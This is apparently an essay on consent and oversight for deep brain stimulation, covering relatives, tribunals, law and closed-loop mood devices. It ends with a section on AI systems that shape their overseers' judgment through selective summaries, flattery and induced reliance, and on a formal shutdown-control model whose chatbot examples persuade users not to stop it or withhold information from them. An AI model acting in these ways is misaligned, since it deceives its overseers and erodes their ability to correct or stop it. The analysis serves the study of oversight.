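Something weaker than a self-binding directive may be more useful for patients who are elated but still have capacity. Gergel and Owen mention savings accounts that charge a penalty for withdrawing money before Christmas. They consider the comparison misleading for mania because such accounts suit people who feel tempted but can still listen to reason. Many mildly elated patients fit that description quite well.

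Such a patient could agree in advance to a low upper limit on the controller, a bank account that needs two signatures for large payments, and a weekly call from the DBS nurse after each change of setting. Patients with capacity could cancel any of these, but would have to ask someone and perhaps wait a few days. The delay would mainly help patients who refuse in haste, but the second signature could also prevent the worst financial losses for other patients, without anyone adjusting the stimulator.

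## Independent checks by relatives, clinicians and tribunals

Relatives, clinicians and tribunals can observe a patient's behaviour without relying on the stimulated brain to report it. Requiring a second signature on large payments is a narrower check of the same kind, because the second person sees what the patient is spending even when the patient finds nothing odd about it.

In the earlier illustrative figures, there is a 71% chance that the setting is good when a patient with altered judgment says "keep it". Suppose that the patient's brother notices nothing wrong 80% of the time when the setting is good and 30% of the time when it is harmful. If he notices nothing, the chance that the setting is good rises to about 87%. If he is worried, it falls to about 41%. These figures hold only if his mistakes are independent of the patient's. A brother who lives abroad and relies on what the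 patient tells him by phone would mostly be repeating the patient's opinion.

### What relatives notice

People who live with a patient see the patient's sleep, spending and temper every day, and sometimes notice changes that the patient does not. *Becoming more oneself?* describes a study by Pham and colleagues, who tested 40 people with Parkinson's disease before surgery and three months after. Close relatives thought the patients had become more likely to act without considering the consequences, but the patients rated themselves as unchanged on this point.

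Levy, Zurawel and colleagues (2023), in *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation*, assessed 48 patients with Parkinson's disease before surgery and an average of 16 months after it. On a questionnaire about behaviour linked to the frontal lobes, families' ratings of the patients worsened by 11.7 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. All the patients and caregivers said the declines in thinking and speech were tolerable given the overall improvement.

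Families do not always see more harm. In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, 49 patients and their care partners rated the characteristics each patient most feared losing. Both groups' ratings rose after surgery. The findings may be compatible, since a patient can stay as kind and funny as he hoped and still start buying things impulsively.

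Relatives are less reliable about whether the device or the disease caused a change. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* summarises interviews with 11 patient-caregiver pairs, in which personality changes were most pronounced when the disease was also progressing. For some of these patients, DBS restored the personality they had before the illness. Researchers also have trouble separating the causes. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, name the lack of randomised trials as a general limitation of the evidence.

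Relatives can call the clinic and try to persuade the patient, but they cannot order a change to the device's settings. They also have their own hopes and grievances. The Brisbane patient's wife first welcomed the change in him, and the family later raised the alarm. A relative's alarm is a good reason to start looking for harm, but the search should not stop just because a relative approves of the change.

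Another problem is that after a year of stimulation, nobody may remember exactly what the patient used to be like. Hurley (2024), in *Staying "True to You" with Deep Brain Stimulation*, proposes that before surgery, the patient and caregiver each write a description of the patient's personality and identity. If the caregiver later sees a change, both can reread what they wrote. Hurley intends the exercise to help patients make their own decisions, so it would be a misuse to treat the descriptions as proof that a patient who has changed must be ill.

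### The treating team and an outside psychiatrist

Unlike most relatives, the treating team knows when each setting changed. If a patient's irritability began two days after a switch to a deeper contact, the team can connect the two. It also has the most practical power, because it controls the programming.

But the team sees the patient briefly, often in an appointment about movement, where an elated patient who walks well looks like a success. Its members chose the device's setting and may not want to hear that it was a mistake. They may also come to see a patient who keeps rejecting their advice as unwell.

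A psychiatrist from outside the clinic has no need to defend the device's settings and can examine the patient's mood and capacity. This psychiatrist's opinion may decide whether others can treat the patient without consent, but it often rests on a single interview, and the finding can depend on the day. The Mental Health Tribunal's *2024–25 Annual Report*, from the Australian state of Victoria, describes a man with severe manic symptoms whose doctors reported that he could not weigh information about electroconvulsive therapy (ECT). Three days after their last review, he was calm at his hearing and the panel found that he had capacity, though the doctors may also have been right when they assessed him.

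An outside psychiatrist who starts by reading the team's conclusions also loses some independence. The psychiatrist would do better to look at the dates of the setting changes, interview the patient and speak to someone who lives with the patient before reading those conclusions.

### A tribunal hearing before surgery

Victorian law treats DBS for psychiatric illness as a form of neurosurgery for mental illness. The patient must consent in writing, and according to the Victorian Department of Health's *Neurosurgery for mental illness*, no guardian, parent or other person can consent for them. The psychiatrist then applies to the Mental Health Tribunal, which has 30 business days to hear and decide the case. A lawyer, a psychiatrist and a community member sit on the panel.

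The panel can approve the operation only if it is satisfied that the patient has given informed consent and will benefit. It must consider the chance of relief, what would probably happen without surgery, the alternatives, the risks and side effects, and the patient's views on all of these. In 2024–25, the tribunal received five applications, all for DBS to treat OCD, and granted them all. One patient came from New South Wales, where the law prohibits DBS for OCD, according to a 2019 article on DBS and mental health law.

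Thomson, Segrave and colleagues (2021), in *Nothing to Lose, Absolutely Everything to Gain*, interviewed six people whom the tribunal had approved for an experimental trial of DBS for severe depression, and five of their caregivers. At the hearing, each candidate sat before the three panel members with the clinical team and, if needed, a support person. Most candidates found the hearing onerous, and it made them anxious. One, who had difficulty retaining information, had worked hard to be well informed because the panel asked so many questions. Some caregivers felt that the hope approval brought was keeping their relative from suicide.

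Thomson and colleagues acknowledge that the hearing may stigmatise people with mental illness, since people with Parkinson's disease do not have to attend one even though cognitive impairment is common among them. They still think the hearing should help ensure that only well-prepared patients with good support go ahead while the benefit for depression remains uncertain.

A panel can more easily establish that a candidate knows the risks than that the risks matter to them. After surgery, one patient remembered being too depressed to care about the risk of death and said of the explanations, "I wasn't listening." The candidates also knew much more about the dangers of surgery than about the effects of stimulation, which they had not yet experienced.

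These hearings examine consent to the implant, and the department's account of the rules mentions no further hearing if the patient later refuses a reduction. The psychiatrist must report the outcome to the state's Chief Psychiatrist within three months of surgery and again after nine to twelve months. Elation that begins in the second year could therefore appear in neither report. Patients with Parkinson's disease never come before the tribunal for their implants.

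### How tribunals judge refusals of ECT

Tribunals have refused applications in other cases. In 2024–25, the Victorian tribunal decided 749 applications to give ECT to adults who were said to lack capacity to consent. It refused 90, and 59% of those refusals were because the patient had capacity.

One woman in the annual report could describe ECT and gave a sensible reason for refusing it, which was that she had lost memories after earlier treatment. But she believed that her doctors were acting out of jealousy and were already giving her ECT, and that refusing would get her discharged immediately. The tribunal decided that these beliefs left her unable to weigh the information.

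Another woman won her case on review. According to Ranges Trader's *VCAT rules electroconvulsive therapy patient had the right to say no* (2025), she rejected her diagnosis and thought she was in hospital under some kind of witness protection programme, but she could explain what ECT involved. The reviewing tribunal found that any delusions had not overwhelmed her decision.

Both panels tried to work out whether the symptoms had taken over the decision. That approach is also right when a patient's refusal of less stimulation is disputed, but it will be harder to apply because a mildly elated patient may hold no false belief that a panel could identify. A panel may also hear from nobody who has watched the patient at home. The Victorian tribunal counted 2,530 carers and family members at the 13,029 hearings of all kinds it held that year.

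### What English law allows without consent

In England and Wales, section 57 of the *Mental Health Act 1983* restricts operations that destroy brain tissue or its functioning. Outside emergencies, such an operation is lawful only if the patient consents, others certify that the patient understands it, and an independent doctor considers it appropriate. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates health services, has said that section 57 does not cover deep brain stimulation (DBS).

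Pugh, Aziz and colleagues (2019), in *Deep brain stimulation and revising the Mental Health Act*, concluded that doctors could technically perform DBS on a psychiatric patient without consent, and for the first three months without independent approval. They called this ethically unacceptable for a risky, experimental treatment. The commission wanted to prevent this by bringing DBS under section 57, but Pugh and colleagues thought that would create two problems.

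Section 62 of the Act lifts the safeguards in emergencies. It permits treatment for more purposes if the treatment is reversible and not hazardous. Implanting electrodes is hazardous, but switching on a stimulator that a patient already has and has tolerated before may be neither hazardous nor irreversible. The table compares the emergency uses that would be lawful without consent.

| Emergency purpose | Destructive brain surgery | ECT | Existing stimulator under section 57 | Existing stimulator under the 2019 proposal |
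|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the patient's life | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prevent serious deterioration | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relieve serious suffering | No | No | Plausibly | No |
| Prevent violence or danger | No | No | Plausibly | No |

The last row worried them most, because professional guidelines reject the use of DBS for law enforcement or social control.

The other problem was Section 57's test of consent, which requires only that the patient can understand the nature, purpose and likely effects of the treatment. Stimulation may change how much weight the patient gives to each fact without impairing this understanding. Pugh and colleagues therefore wanted a separate section for DBS that would require capacity under the Mental Capacity Act, which includes the ability to weigh information.

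Parliament has since adopted part of this idea. The Mental Health Act 2025 will apply the fuller capacity test to section 57. It does not add DBS to the treatments that the section covers, though ministers can add treatments by regulation. The change to the test was not among the provisions due to start in February 2026, which Fitzpatrick and Viggers (2026) list in *The Mental Health Act 2025*.

### When a clinician may lower the current anyway

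If a patient who lives at home refuses a reduction, a clinician in England can go ahead only if the patient lacks capacity and the change is in the patient's best interests.

Section 63 of the Mental Health Act lets the clinician in charge treat a detained patient's mental disorder without consent, even if the patient has capacity. 39 Essex Chambers' *A Healthcare, B NHS Trust v CC* describes a case in which the judge held that this power could cover dialysis, because the patient's kidney failure was a manifestation of the mental disorder. On that reasoning, the power would probably also cover turning down a stimulator to end a detained patient's mania.

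Clinicians do not have to use this power. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Capacity Report* (2025) discusses a man whose overwhelming desire for control led him to make choices bad for his physical health. The judge found that he had capacity and that his clinician could lawfully decide not to impose treatment under section 63. A second opinion had supported this plan, and no doctor proposed treating him against his will.

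The 2025 Act will require a clinician to have a compelling reason and a certificate from an independent doctor before giving medicine to a detained patient who has capacity and refuses it. A stimulator setting is not a medicine, so this protection does not seem to cover it, and these patients may then be better protected against a new tablet than against a new setting.

### An asymmetric rule for less and more

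A clinic could also set its own rule, under which it would immediately honour a user's request for less stimulation but hold a review if the user refused a reduction.

One reason for the difference is that a complaint made despite elation deserves more trust than contentment that the elation may have produced. A mistaken reduction is also usually easier to correct than a mistaken refusal, because a patient who feels stiff or miserable will ask for the current to be raised again. The patient also keeps the veto under this review, because the setting stays the same unless the patient agrees to a change or turns out to lack capacity.

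The review could follow Pugh and colleagues' proposal that clinicians discuss patients' understanding and reasons several times, before and during treatment. Other professionals, patient advocates and any relatives who might have to decide for the patient could contribute. A patient with capacity can forbid the clinic to share information with relatives, but the clinic can still listen to relatives who call.

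Reviewers will sometimes be wrong. Suppose again that stimulation caused 20 of 100 refusals. If the reviewers recognise 80% of those 20 and wrongly suspect 10% of the other 80, they will suspect 24 patients, eight of them wrongly. A suspicion should therefore lead to a proper capacity assessment, and never directly to a lower setting. Patients may also learn that they will see a psychiatrist only if they refuse, and stop telling the clinic what they think. The clinic can reduce this risk by keeping the review short and routine, and by telling patients about it before offering the reduction.

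Honouring every request for less stimulation can also be dangerous. A few Parkinson's patients have needed intensive care after their stimulation failed. In the depression trial, patients linked turning the device on and off to panic attacks, feelings of detachment and manic episodes.

Low mood may also prompt the request. Thomson and colleagues report that some patients had urges to harm themselves, or a further drop in mood or motivation, which they attributed to particular settings. A patient in that state might ask to have the stimulator turned off because nothing seems worth the trouble. But the unwanted effects in the trial mostly went away when clinicians adjusted the settings, so the request could be both a symptom of a bad setting and the right response to it. Waiting for a review before acting on the request might prolong the harm.

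The rule works best for small reductions, which a clinic can make the same day. If a patient asks for a complete stop, someone should check straight away for suicidal thoughts and physical danger, offer another setting, and arrange supervision and a quick restart if needed. A patient with capacity who still wants the device off should have it turned off. Many patients can turn it off themselves at home, so a clinic that makes them wait may only lose the chance to supervise.

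### Happiness that other people dislike

Relatives and doctors can mistake a mood they dislike for an illness. The six people in the depression study had lived with their diagnosis for 18 years on average. One said it had taken time to get used to being happy, and others had to adjust to joy, anger and pride. A husband who has known his wife as quiet and compliant for two decades may think her first real argument with him is a side effect.

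Doctors have also treated wishes they disapproved of as symptoms. Hurley recounts that Robert Heath, an early American experimenter with brain electrodes, used stimulation to try to "cure" homosexuality. A clinic that lowers the current because a patient has become too cheerful could be making the same mistake.

Reviewers should therefore have to name a harm other than the mood itself, such as new debts, dangerous driving or several nights without sleep, and say when it began. Patients sometimes recognise such a harm themselves. After one adjustment, a patient in the depression trial could not stop talking and found this very frightening. If the reviewers find only that a patient is happier and more talkative than the family is used to, they have no grounds for overriding the refusal, though the family may need help with the change.

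## Consent to devices that adjust mood and motivation automatically

Reviewers who suspect that stimulation caused a patient's new debts can check whether the spending began soon after a change of setting. This works if clinicians change the setting a few times a year. It is much harder with closed-loop stimulation, in which a controller automatically adjusts the current based on signals it measures, because the controller may make hundreds of adjustments in a day. In psychiatric illness, those adjustments are meant to change how the patient feels.

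### From a brain signal to a burst of current

*Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues, 2021) reports the first personalised trial for depression. The patient was a 36-year-old woman who had been severely depressed since childhood. Neither combinations of antidepressants nor electroconvulsive therapy had helped her.

The researchers first looked for a brain signal that rose and fell with her symptoms. For ten days she had ten temporary electrodes in her brain, and she completed 335 ratings of her depression and anxiety. The researchers used the ratings to define severe and mild symptom states, then searched for brain activity that differed between them. They used only recordings made at least an hour away from any stimulation, to limit its influence on the signal. The strength of a fast rhythm called gamma in the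 amygdala, a region involved in emotion, distinguished the two states with 77% accuracy.

The researchers tried stimulating different places in the patient's brain. Her symptoms improved most reliably when they stimulated the right ventral capsule and ventral striatum, where one pair of contacts helped in 11 of 13 attempts. Surgeons then implanted a device approved for epilepsy, with one lead in the amygdala to measure gamma activity and another at the stimulation site.

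For the first two and a half months, the device recorded without stimulating while the team adjusted the detector. After that, it delivered six seconds of current whenever gamma crossed a fixed threshold. The team limited it to 300 bursts a day, or 30 minutes in total, because stimulation in the evening disturbed her sleep. On 81% of days the device reached the limit, on average at 7.40 p.m., and it started again at 7 a.m. On those days, she typically received a burst about every two and a half minutes until the device reached the limit.

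She did not feel the bursts begin. The team had looked for a burst that helped her without her noticing it, so that it would not interrupt what she was doing. When they doubled the current or used different contacts, she could tell that stimulation was on, and in some tests it helped her less. She did notice the result, saying in The Swaddle's *Brain Implant Offers Hope For Treatment‑Resistant Depression* that her depressive thoughts still came up, but "it's just…poof…the cycle stops."

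Her own rating of her depression fell from 77 to 23 by the morning after treatment began. On a standard scale, her score fell from 33 to 14 within 12 days, and some months later it was below 10, which counts as remission. The number of times the device detected the signal each day followed her mood far better than chance would predict. This suggests that the trigger was related to her symptoms. To show that the timing of the bursts made the treatment work, the researchers would have had to compare it with the same amount of stimulation on a fixed schedule.

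### Trials in depression and OCD since 2021

That comparison is part of PReSiDio, the larger trial in which she took part. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* (2025) describes the trial's three stages: temporary mapping, implantation and tuning, and a blinded crossover. In the crossover, patients receive closed-loop stimulation in one period and bursts on a fixed schedule in another, in random order. The registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Major Depression (PReSiDio)*, also lists a condition with stimulation off, and the trial was still enrolling in 2026. *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*, by Krystal, Chang and colleagues, lists six participants but gives no results for the group.

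UCSF has a similar trial for bipolar depression, described in *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Bipolar Depression*. The choice of trigger matters even more there, because a device that responds only to signs of depression can stop stimulating when they disappear but cannot detect the start of mania.

Other researchers are still looking for signals that a device could use to adjust itself. In a randomised trial in China, 26 people with depression received stimulation of the nucleus accumbens and the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a structure linked to anxiety. HealthDay's *Deep brain stimulation yields improvements in refractory depression* (2025) gives a response rate of 50% and a remission rate of 35% in the open-label phase, when patients knew they were receiving stimulation. The device did not adjust itself, but *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain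 stimulation think tank* (2026) reports that a slow rhythm in the bed nucleus tracked both depression and passing anxiety. A future device could use this rhythm to adjust stimulation automatically.

Nho, Rolle and colleagues (2024) reported the first use of responsive stimulation for OCD, in one patient. In *Human orbitofrontal neural activity is linked to obsessive-compulsive behavioral dynamics*, Nho, Qiu and colleagues (2026) exposed three patients to things that triggered their obsessions. Distress and gamma activity in part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, rose together in 79% of the trials. Each patient had one session of stimulation, during which distress fell from 8 to 6, 10 to 5 and 8 to 4 on a ten-point scale, and gamma activity also fell. Sham stimulation, tested in two of the patients, brought no improvement. The tests lasted a few minutes, and the stimulation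 did not yet respond to gamma activity.

Researchers at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center plan to recruit up to ten OCD patients for a randomised, double-blind crossover trial with "Towards Closed Loop" in its title, according to FindATrial's *Deep brain stimulation for severe, treatment-resistant OCD*. The trial's start date was June 2026.

The evidence for automatic adjustment in psychiatry comes from very few people. *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders* (2025) searched 583 articles and found five studies that had tested it, each with one to five participants. *Closed-loop neuromodulation*, a review published in September 2026, still presents the single patient from 2021 as the landmark result for depression. A patient considering such a device should hear this before any explanation of how the controller works.

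### Agreeing to a rule instead of a setting

A patient with an ordinary stimulator can try a setting in the clinic and say whether it is acceptable. With a closed-loop device, the patient agrees to a rule that determines when the device stimulates, and sometimes how strongly, in situations that have not yet occurred.

| Part of the rule | In the 2021 trial | What a patient might ask |
|---|---|---|
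| Signal | Gamma in the amygdala | What else could raise it? |
| Threshold | A fixed level of gamma | How bad do I have to feel before it acts? |
| Dose | Six seconds at 1 milliamp | Will I notice? |
| Limit | 300 bursts a day | What happens when they run out? |
| Changes to the rule | The team tuned the detector before treatment | Will you ask me before you change it again? |

People with automatic insulin pumps already consent to a dosing rule rather than to each dose. But a blood test can show that the pump is giving too much insulin, and the wearer usually has no reason to like the error. If a mood device gives too much current, the user may experience the error as successful treatment.

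A rule can also be easier to agree to than a setting that clinicians may keep changing. The woman could know in advance that she would never receive more than 30 minutes of current a day. If the clinic cannot raise that limit without asking her, she can rely on a limit built into the device more than on a clinician's intention to be careful.

The threshold is harder to explain, because it determines which low moods the device treats. During the mapping, the researchers had the woman recall events from her life, watch films and use social media to vary her mood. A detector based on such recordings has no information about why someone is sad. It might respond to grief at a funeral as it does to a depressive episode, and some patients would want to be able to pause it that day.

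The device can also respond to something other than mood. Automatic adjustment is already commercially available for Parkinson's disease, and *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease* (2025) describes devices that adjusted wrongly because of electrical artefacts in the signal. A patient with Parkinson's might notice the stiffness that follows, but a depressed patient might mistake the effect of a wrong adjustment for an ordinary bad day.

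Because the woman could not feel the bursts, she also could not object to any particular one. She could still object to the treatment as a whole, but only if she connected a change in her life with the device. Making every burst noticeable would let her object to individual bursts, but it would interrupt her 300 times a day and might make the treatment less effective. A log that she could read in the evening would be a better compromise. It would let her see, for example, that the number of bursts had doubled since the clinic changed the threshold.

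### A controller that aims for satisfied patients

Suppose that a future controller adjusts the current to obtain the highest possible rating from the patient. It can raise the rating by improving the patient's life or by changing how the patient rates it. Let u be the strength of stimulation, g(u) its effect on how well the patient's life goes, and b(u) the amount by which it shifts the rating without improving anything. The reported score is

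r(u) = g(u) + b(u)

For illustration, take g(u) = 6u − u² and b(u) = 2u, in arbitrary units.

| Strength u | Effect on life g | Shift in rating b | Reported score r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The patient's life goes best at a stimulation strength of 3, but the controller follows the patient's ratings and chooses 4. Much the same would happen with other numbers. At the best setting, a slight increase in current barely changes the patient's life, so if it still raises the rating, the controller will set the current too high. Collecting more ratings would not help, since they would all contain the same error. But a patient who always adds two points does no harm, because the highest rating stays at the same strength.

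A controller programmed to maximise the Tübingen patient's reported happiness would have set his device to 4 volts, a setting his neurologist declined to give him. Programming it to minimise anxiety as well would not have changed the result, because he reported no anxiety at 4 volts.

Brain stimulation can change how patients judge the same things. In the double-blind study *Affective modulation of the associative-limbic subthalamic nucleus*, ten patients with OCD rated emotional pictures with stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus on and off. With stimulation on, they rated mildly pleasant pictures as more pleasant and mildly unpleasant ones as less unpleasant. If stimulation has the same effect on how a patient judges a quarrel or an overdraft, their satisfaction could rise while their circumstances stayed the same.

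But a shift in ratings is not always an error. Depressed people often judge their lives too harshly, and the picture-test paper suggests that stimulation may reduce a similar negative bias in OCD. Some of b(u) in the formula may therefore be part of the recovery. How a person feels is also part of how well their life goes, so any measure of g(u) must include it. The ratings alone cannot show when stimulation stops correcting a negative bias and starts creating a positive one. A better sign is whether the patient still complains when something goes wrong.

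The 2021 device did not have this problem in its pure form, because its controller followed a brain signal with a fixed threshold and did not try to raise her ratings. But people can introduce the problem when they tune a device. *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation* (2018) describes how clinicians adjusted stimulation for OCD largely by its immediate effects on anxiety, mood and energy, and treated sudden mirth as a guide to good settings. According to *Disruption of neural periodicity predicts clinical response after deep brain stimulation* (2024), mood and energy can change at once, while OCD symptoms may take months to improve. Anyone who tunes the device by what changes during an appointment is therefore mostly tuning mood. The result can be a patient like Denys's, who was happy while her compulsions continued.

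Using a brain signal instead of ratings leaves the difficulty in place, because someone has to establish what the signal means, usually by asking the patient. *Intracranial electrophysiological biomarkers of compulsivity in obsessive–compulsive disorder* acknowledges that signals recorded during compulsions may partly reflect a fall in anxiety, and that the chosen rating scale may have missed what patients felt. Stimulation might also suppress a signal without relieving the illness. In the 2021 trial, gamma fell in the two tests that improved the woman's symptoms and not in the three that didn't. That is encouraging, but five tests are too few to rule out that stimulation could lower gamma without relieving depression. If that happened, the device would stimulate less often, and its log would suggest recovery while the patient was still depressed.

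### Targets, outside measures and renewed consent

One partial remedy is to fix the target before stimulation begins. The patient and clinicians could write down what would count as improvement, such as two fewer hours of washing a day or a return to work, and agree on a mood rating that is good enough. A controller that used the lowest strength with a reported score of at least 15 would select strength 3 in the table, the best setting. With a target of 12, it would select strength 2, which is as good for the patient as strength 4 at half the strength.

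In practice, nobody can observe what the table's two middle columns describe, so the right target is partly a guess. The need for some limits also becomes obvious only with experience, as it did when the woman's sleep was disturbed. The patient will then revise the target while under the device's influence. The clinic could therefore apply its asymmetric rule for current to limits as well, and hold a review only before loosening a limit.

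Measures other than self-report can help because they do not depend on the patient's opinion. A Baylor College of Medicine trial with five OCD patients uses facial expressions (ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Phase II Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*). Programmers switch the current off for about 30 seconds, then raise it quickly to provoke a burst of mirth. Software measures the strength and speed of the smile on video, and researchers use these recordings to train a classifier to recognise when stimulation is too strong. The registry entry gives no results. In related work, Goodman and colleagues use mirth and talkativeness as stand-ins for hypomania, partly because patients' reports do not follow the same time scale as brain recordings (*Proceedings of the 10th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, 2023).

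The 2024 study of neural periodicity describes smiling and talking more as possible early signs of a good response to treatment, but overstimulation also causes an exaggerated form of this behaviour. Sleep, spending and missed appointments would be slower measures, but they are closer to the harms that justify a change.

If a classifier lowered the current automatically, the elated patient would have no chance to refuse the reduction. The patient might have agreed to this in advance, which would make the device a kind of self-binding directive. But the directive that Gergel and Owen defend takes effect only when assessors find that the patient lacks capacity, and a classifier that detects smiles does not assess capacity. A patient who still has capacity should therefore be able to turn off the automatic reduction and return to a setting agreed with the clinic. If a patient seems to be losing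 capacity, the classifier could prompt the nurse to call.

Clinics could also ask for consent again at regular intervals. A procedure in the Baylor trial could make the second answer more informative. Over four weeks, patients receive full stimulation for one week, half strength for the next and none for the last two. They know that stimulation will stop at some point, but not when. The procedure is meant to show whether symptoms return, but a clinician could also ask each week whether the patient wants to keep the device's rule. Because patients would be unsure how much stimulation they were receiving, it would be harder for them to repeat an answer based only on that knowledge.

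This is too risky and unpleasant to repeat every year, since patients may relapse. A routine renewal could instead cover the log of bursts, any changes to the threshold, and what has happened in the patient's life since the last renewal. The clinic also has to decide what happens if the patient does not renew. Stopping suddenly could bring the illness back, so the original agreement should name a fixed, modest setting to use while the patient decides. A software update that changes the signal or the threshold creates a new rule, which the old consent should not cover.

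### Staying involved in an automatic treatment

An override would let the user control the device between these renewals. In *Personal Responsibility in the Age of User-Controlled Neuroprosthetics*, Brown, Moore and colleagues (2016) imagine Janet, a 64-year-old with Parkinson's disease whose stimulation impairs her speech. If an automatic device switched on halfway through an important presentation, she would probably prefer the tremor to impaired speech. They favour a device that runs automatically until the user gives a command, which Janet would do by thought.

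Janet can compare tremor with slurred speech because stimulation leaves her opinion of both much as it was. But a mood device may change the user's opinion of what they are controlling. Full control over her dial did not protect the woman with the thalamic electrode. An override that can only pause or reduce stimulation would avoid that danger, although a patient in despair might use it to abandon a treatment that was about to help.

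Users' reports about control are mixed. Richter cites research in which users of brain implants saw themselves as active operators, and a larger ethical literature in which others reported alienation or a lack of control. Two people with Parkinson's disease said they felt like "a robot" and "an electric doll" after DBS. Yet in interviews by Merner and colleagues, the wish for control declined after surgery. Some people may be glad of a device they do not have to think about. In the 2025 Parkinson's study, six of eight patients chose to keep automatic adjustment after trying it, though they knew which mode was on. These patients were mostly judging their movement, so their choices are weak evidence of how people would feel about automatic adjustment of their mood.

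Brown and colleagues also draw on a relational view of autonomy, which requires both that a patient make an informed choice to have the implant and that they can fit it into daily life with support from other people. One of the co-authors, the philosopher Sara Goering, applied this view to closed-loop psychiatric devices with other colleagues in 2017. They feared that automatic adjustment could exclude the person from the process, but suggested that a neural device might support someone's agency, as other people can. A friend who notices that you are sinking into gloomy thoughts and distracts you does not make the rest of your day less your own. The woman in the 2021 trial similarly described her device as an addition to her therapy and self-care.

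The comparison with a friend has limits. A patient can ask a friend why they interrupted, argue with them, or avoid them for a week, but can't respond in these ways to a six-second burst of current that nobody feels. Friends can also be controlling, so the relational view needs a way to distinguish support from domination. The patient's feeling of being supported is not enough to show the difference, because the current may have produced that feeling too.

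Richter separates operational, strategic and moral autonomy, and argues that people can hand the lower levels to a device without giving up their moral autonomy. The device could make operational decisions, such as when to deliver a burst of stimulation, while the patient would still decide what sort of life the treatment should make possible. This division works well for tremor but is less secure for mood, because thousands of small operational changes may gradually alter what the patient thinks a good life is.

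A good reply to some of these objections, on the relational view, is that the device is only one of the patient's relationships. His sister can ask why he no longer minds losing his job, and a clinician can show him what he wrote before the operation. They are more likely to ask if they know what the device responds to and when the clinic last changed the rule, so a patient who wants their help should be able to share the device's log with them.

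## AI systems that shape the judgment of their overseers

An overseer is a person with authority to approve, correct or stop an AI system. Much of what overseers know about a system may come from the system itself, which writes the report they read and answers their questions. If its output also changes what they believe or care about, an observer may learn as little from their approval as from a patient with a brain implant who says "keep it" while elated.

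### How a system can influence an approval

Suppose an office manager must approve each payment proposed by an AI agent, a system that uses tools such as an accounts program to carry out tasks in many steps. She can reject any payment, but the agent can still affect what she decides.

An AI agent can shape its overseer's judgment by selecting what she sees. A day's work may produce thousands of lines of records, but she reads a one-page summary. If the agent checked 20 suppliers and found problems with four, a summary that describes only the other 16 can be entirely accurate and still lead her to approve a bad payment. The agent may also argue for a payment or praise her skill at choosing suppliers, which could make her less likely to look for mistakes.

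Reliance can change a manager's judgment without any persuasive message, though it takes longer. After 500 correct payments, the manager has good reason to check less, and after a year of this she may no longer know how to check the payments herself.

Training can strengthen these influences, because developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Suppose raters approve 70% of plain answers and 80% of flattering ones, and each round of training reproduces the two styles in proportion to how many answers of each style were approved. The ratio of flattering to plain answers then grows by a factor of 8/7 each round. If 10% of answers are flattering at the start, about 62% will be flattering after 20 rounds. Real training is more complicated, but it can still turn a small bias in the raters into a large bias in the system without anyone intending it. A mood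 device tuned to patients' ratings has the same weakness.

### A working stop button that nobody presses

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define control in a way that covers both the stop button and the person who might press it. In their model, a system first does something that may affect the user. The user decides whether to ask for a shutdown, and the system then complies or does not. They call a system shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

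1. Obedience: it always shuts down if the user asks.
2. Vigilance: it behaves in such a way that the user asks for a shutdown whenever one is needed.
3. Caution: the user can expect no harm from shutting it down.

Let H = 0 stand for a request to shut down, S = 0 for an actual shutdown, U for how well things go for the user (with zero as a neutral level), and I for the information the user has. The conditions are then

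obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

vigilance: if E[U | I] < E[U when S = 0 | I], then H = 0

caution: E[U when S = 0] ≥ 0

The expression do(H = 0) refers to what would happen if the user gave the order, even if the user never would, so a system can be perfectly obedient without ever receiving it.

Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. As an illustration, half the users gain 1 from a longer conversation and half lose 2, perhaps because they need the sleep, while stopping is worth 0 to everyone. The chatbot first either talks normally or persuades users that they want to stay. It then closes if the user presses stop.

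| | Talks normally | Persuades users to stay |
|---|---|---|
| Closes if the user presses stop | Always | Always |
| Users who gain from talking | Stay (+1) | Stay (+1) |
| Users who lose from talking | Press stop (0) | Stay (−2) |
| Average result | +0.5 | −0.5 |

An engineer who tested only the button would pass both versions, but the persuasive version fails on vigilance. Vigilance closely resembles the condition that a patient would decide differently if the device's setting were harmful.

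The caution condition rules out a system that makes itself so indispensable that a sensible user would never stop it. A brain stimulator might fail this condition for the OCD patients who felt worse with the device off than they had before treatment.

The definition still permits some manipulation. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a system could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power and still meet the definition, because a vigilant user would let it continue. It could also alter the user's mood or preferences, as long as the user was still better off overall.

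They think the definition stops a system from avoiding shutdown by withholding information, but this claim seems too strong. Suppose that the users who lose from talking lose only 0.5, and that the chatbot hides from all users which group they are in. Each user can then expect to gain 0.25 by staying, so a vigilant user need not press stop. All three conditions hold, yet half the users are worse off, and if users had known their group, the average result would have been 0.5. A user's vigilance depends on the information they have, which the system may control.

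A system that works out when stopping would be best for the user can still leave the user without control. In another version of the chatbot example, the system manipulates the user and disobeys the resulting instruction, but shuts down whenever the user's real interests require it. The user does well, but the lack of control would become obvious if the user began to care about being obeyed. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to a property called non-obstruction. A non-obstructive system does at least as well for the user as shutting down would, even if the user's values change, as long as the change leaves the user's vigilance intact.

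These proofs are about a model that is hard to apply. To check for vigilance directly, developers would need to know what is good for the user, and if they knew that, they would have much less need for the user's instructions. Carey and Everitt accept this and suggest looking for practical approximations.

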